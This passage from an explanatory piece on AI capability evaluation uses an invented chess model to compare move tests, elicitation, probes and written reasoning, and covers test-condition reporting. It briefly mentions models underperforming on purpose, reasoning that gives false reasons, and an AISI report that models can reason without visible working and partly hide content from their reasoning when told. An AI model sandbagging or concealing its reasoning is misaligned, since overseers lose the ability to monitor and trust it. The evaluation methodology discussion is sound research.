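The control changes what the third line means. The model plays the mating move in 41 per cent of positions, but it often plays the same check when it isn't mate. The difference between the two rates shows that the model played the move only where it was mate in at least 11 per cent of pairs. In the other pairs where it gave mate, it may favour checks whether or not they are mate. With 1,000 positions, the margin of error on the 41 per cent is about 3 points either way.

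From this table, the evaluator could write: "The model encodes which moves give mate, and this has a small effect on its choice of move. It plays 41 per cent of available mates when asked for a move, and 83 per cent when the prompt tells it to look for mate." Writing only that the model can't find mates, or only that it knows when it has one, would be misleading. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model has the capability if "reliably" means 80 per cent of the time but not if it means 90, so the evaluator should set the threshold for "reliably" before seeing the results.

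The wording of the elicitation prompt also matters, because a prompt can give the model a fact that it might not have worked out. "White has a mate in one" does this, while "Check whether any move gives mate" only gives the model a method it can apply to every position. If the evaluator fine-tunes the model instead, the reported result also needs a control for what the training taught.

### Errors that each line invites

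Tests of a model's moves and answers tend to understate its ability. A poor prompt or a wrong threshold can hide what the model can do, and a model may also perform below its ability on purpose. Elicitation reduces these errors but can't rule them out, so a low score after elicitation shows only that the methods tried did not produce a high score.

Probes tend to overstate ability because they can read out information that the network never combines or uses. Editing the network's internal representations gives better evidence that it uses them, although both successful and failed edits can mislead.

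Probes have another limitation that better controls can't remove. To train one, researchers need to know the right answers. Chalmers points out that these are much harder to get in realistic cases than in a board game, and for an open scientific question nobody has them yet. Researchers could train a probe for truth on settled questions and apply it to an open one, but Friedman and Duede warn that it may have learned to detect something close to truth, such as what experts widely believe. Truth and expert belief nearly always agree on settled questions, but they may differ on an open one, and researchers would have no label to show the difference. A probe can therefore suggest an answer that the evaluator doesn't know, but it can't establish that the answer is correct.

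Methods that need no labels, such as sparse autoencoders, can find concepts nobody thought to look for, but they rarely show what the model represents about those concepts.

According to Chalmers, a model's written reasoning often gives false reasons for its answer and probably leaves out much of what led to it.

### Why silence is weak evidence of ignorance

If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention the checkmate, an evaluator can't safely conclude that the model missed it. This inference is becoming even weaker as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

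AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In one test, the institute gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. These times measure the difficulty of the problems, not how long the models took.

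A strong chess player can find a mate in one in seconds, so a model like this could easily find it without visible reasoning.

The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The researchers don't say how often models leave content out without being told to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

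### Which line a decision needs

A company that wants to know whether a model will work reliably in its product should look at how the model behaves under that product's conditions. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from one that is specific to a deployment. A model that has memorised the answers may be perfectly reliable in a product that never gives it a new question. Conversely, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text, although the product can't deliver any. A company that plans simply to ask the invented chess model for a move should expect 41 per cent, however good the probe is.

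An official who wants an upper limit on a dangerous ability needs the result after elicitation, since other people may find better prompts than those in ordinary use. The standard for success should be low if a user can try many times and recognise a correct answer. If a probe shows that the model clearly encodes the relevant facts but elicitation has little effect, a stronger method might still succeed, so the evaluator shouldn't present the current score as a limit.

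Someone who has to rely on a model's explanations needs both the line for reports and the line for use. The invented model calls a move mate in 35 per cent of the positions where the move isn't mate, so its reports are worth little unless someone checks them. The line for use matters because even accurate reports wouldn't show that the model chose its move for the reason it gives.

A hospital that uses a probe as a separate monitor, as the triage researchers suggested, needs only the first line.

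### Recording the test conditions

These figures mean little without a description of how the evaluator got them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, set out what such a description can include: the model's name and version, whether it has had extra fine-tuning, the sampling settings, the tools, the token limit, the prompts and the source of the test questions. The evaluator should distinguish the quality of interest, such as sound reasoning, from the number used as a proxy for it, and should report results with baselines and confidence intervals. If another AI model marks the answers, it should ideally come from a different family than the model being tested, because models tend to favour answers from their own family.

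The stakes are partly legal because the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several of its main provisions, as Carro and colleagues note. Their framework, however, describes how people run evaluations but doesn't prescribe how much effort evaluators should put into elicitation.

Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to test each model under several sets of conditions and judge it by its best result. This conflicts with the common practice of giving every model the same prompts. HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, does this because it treats the choice of prompt as part of user behavior. Harding and Sharadin reply that the same prompt can hold one model back more than another, so identical conditions don't give a fair comparison of ability.

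Suppose a second chess model plays a higher share of mates than the first when both are simply asked for a move (60 per cent against 41), but a lower share when each is given its own best prompt (65 per cent against 83). Anyone who ranks the two models in a report has to state which comparison they used.
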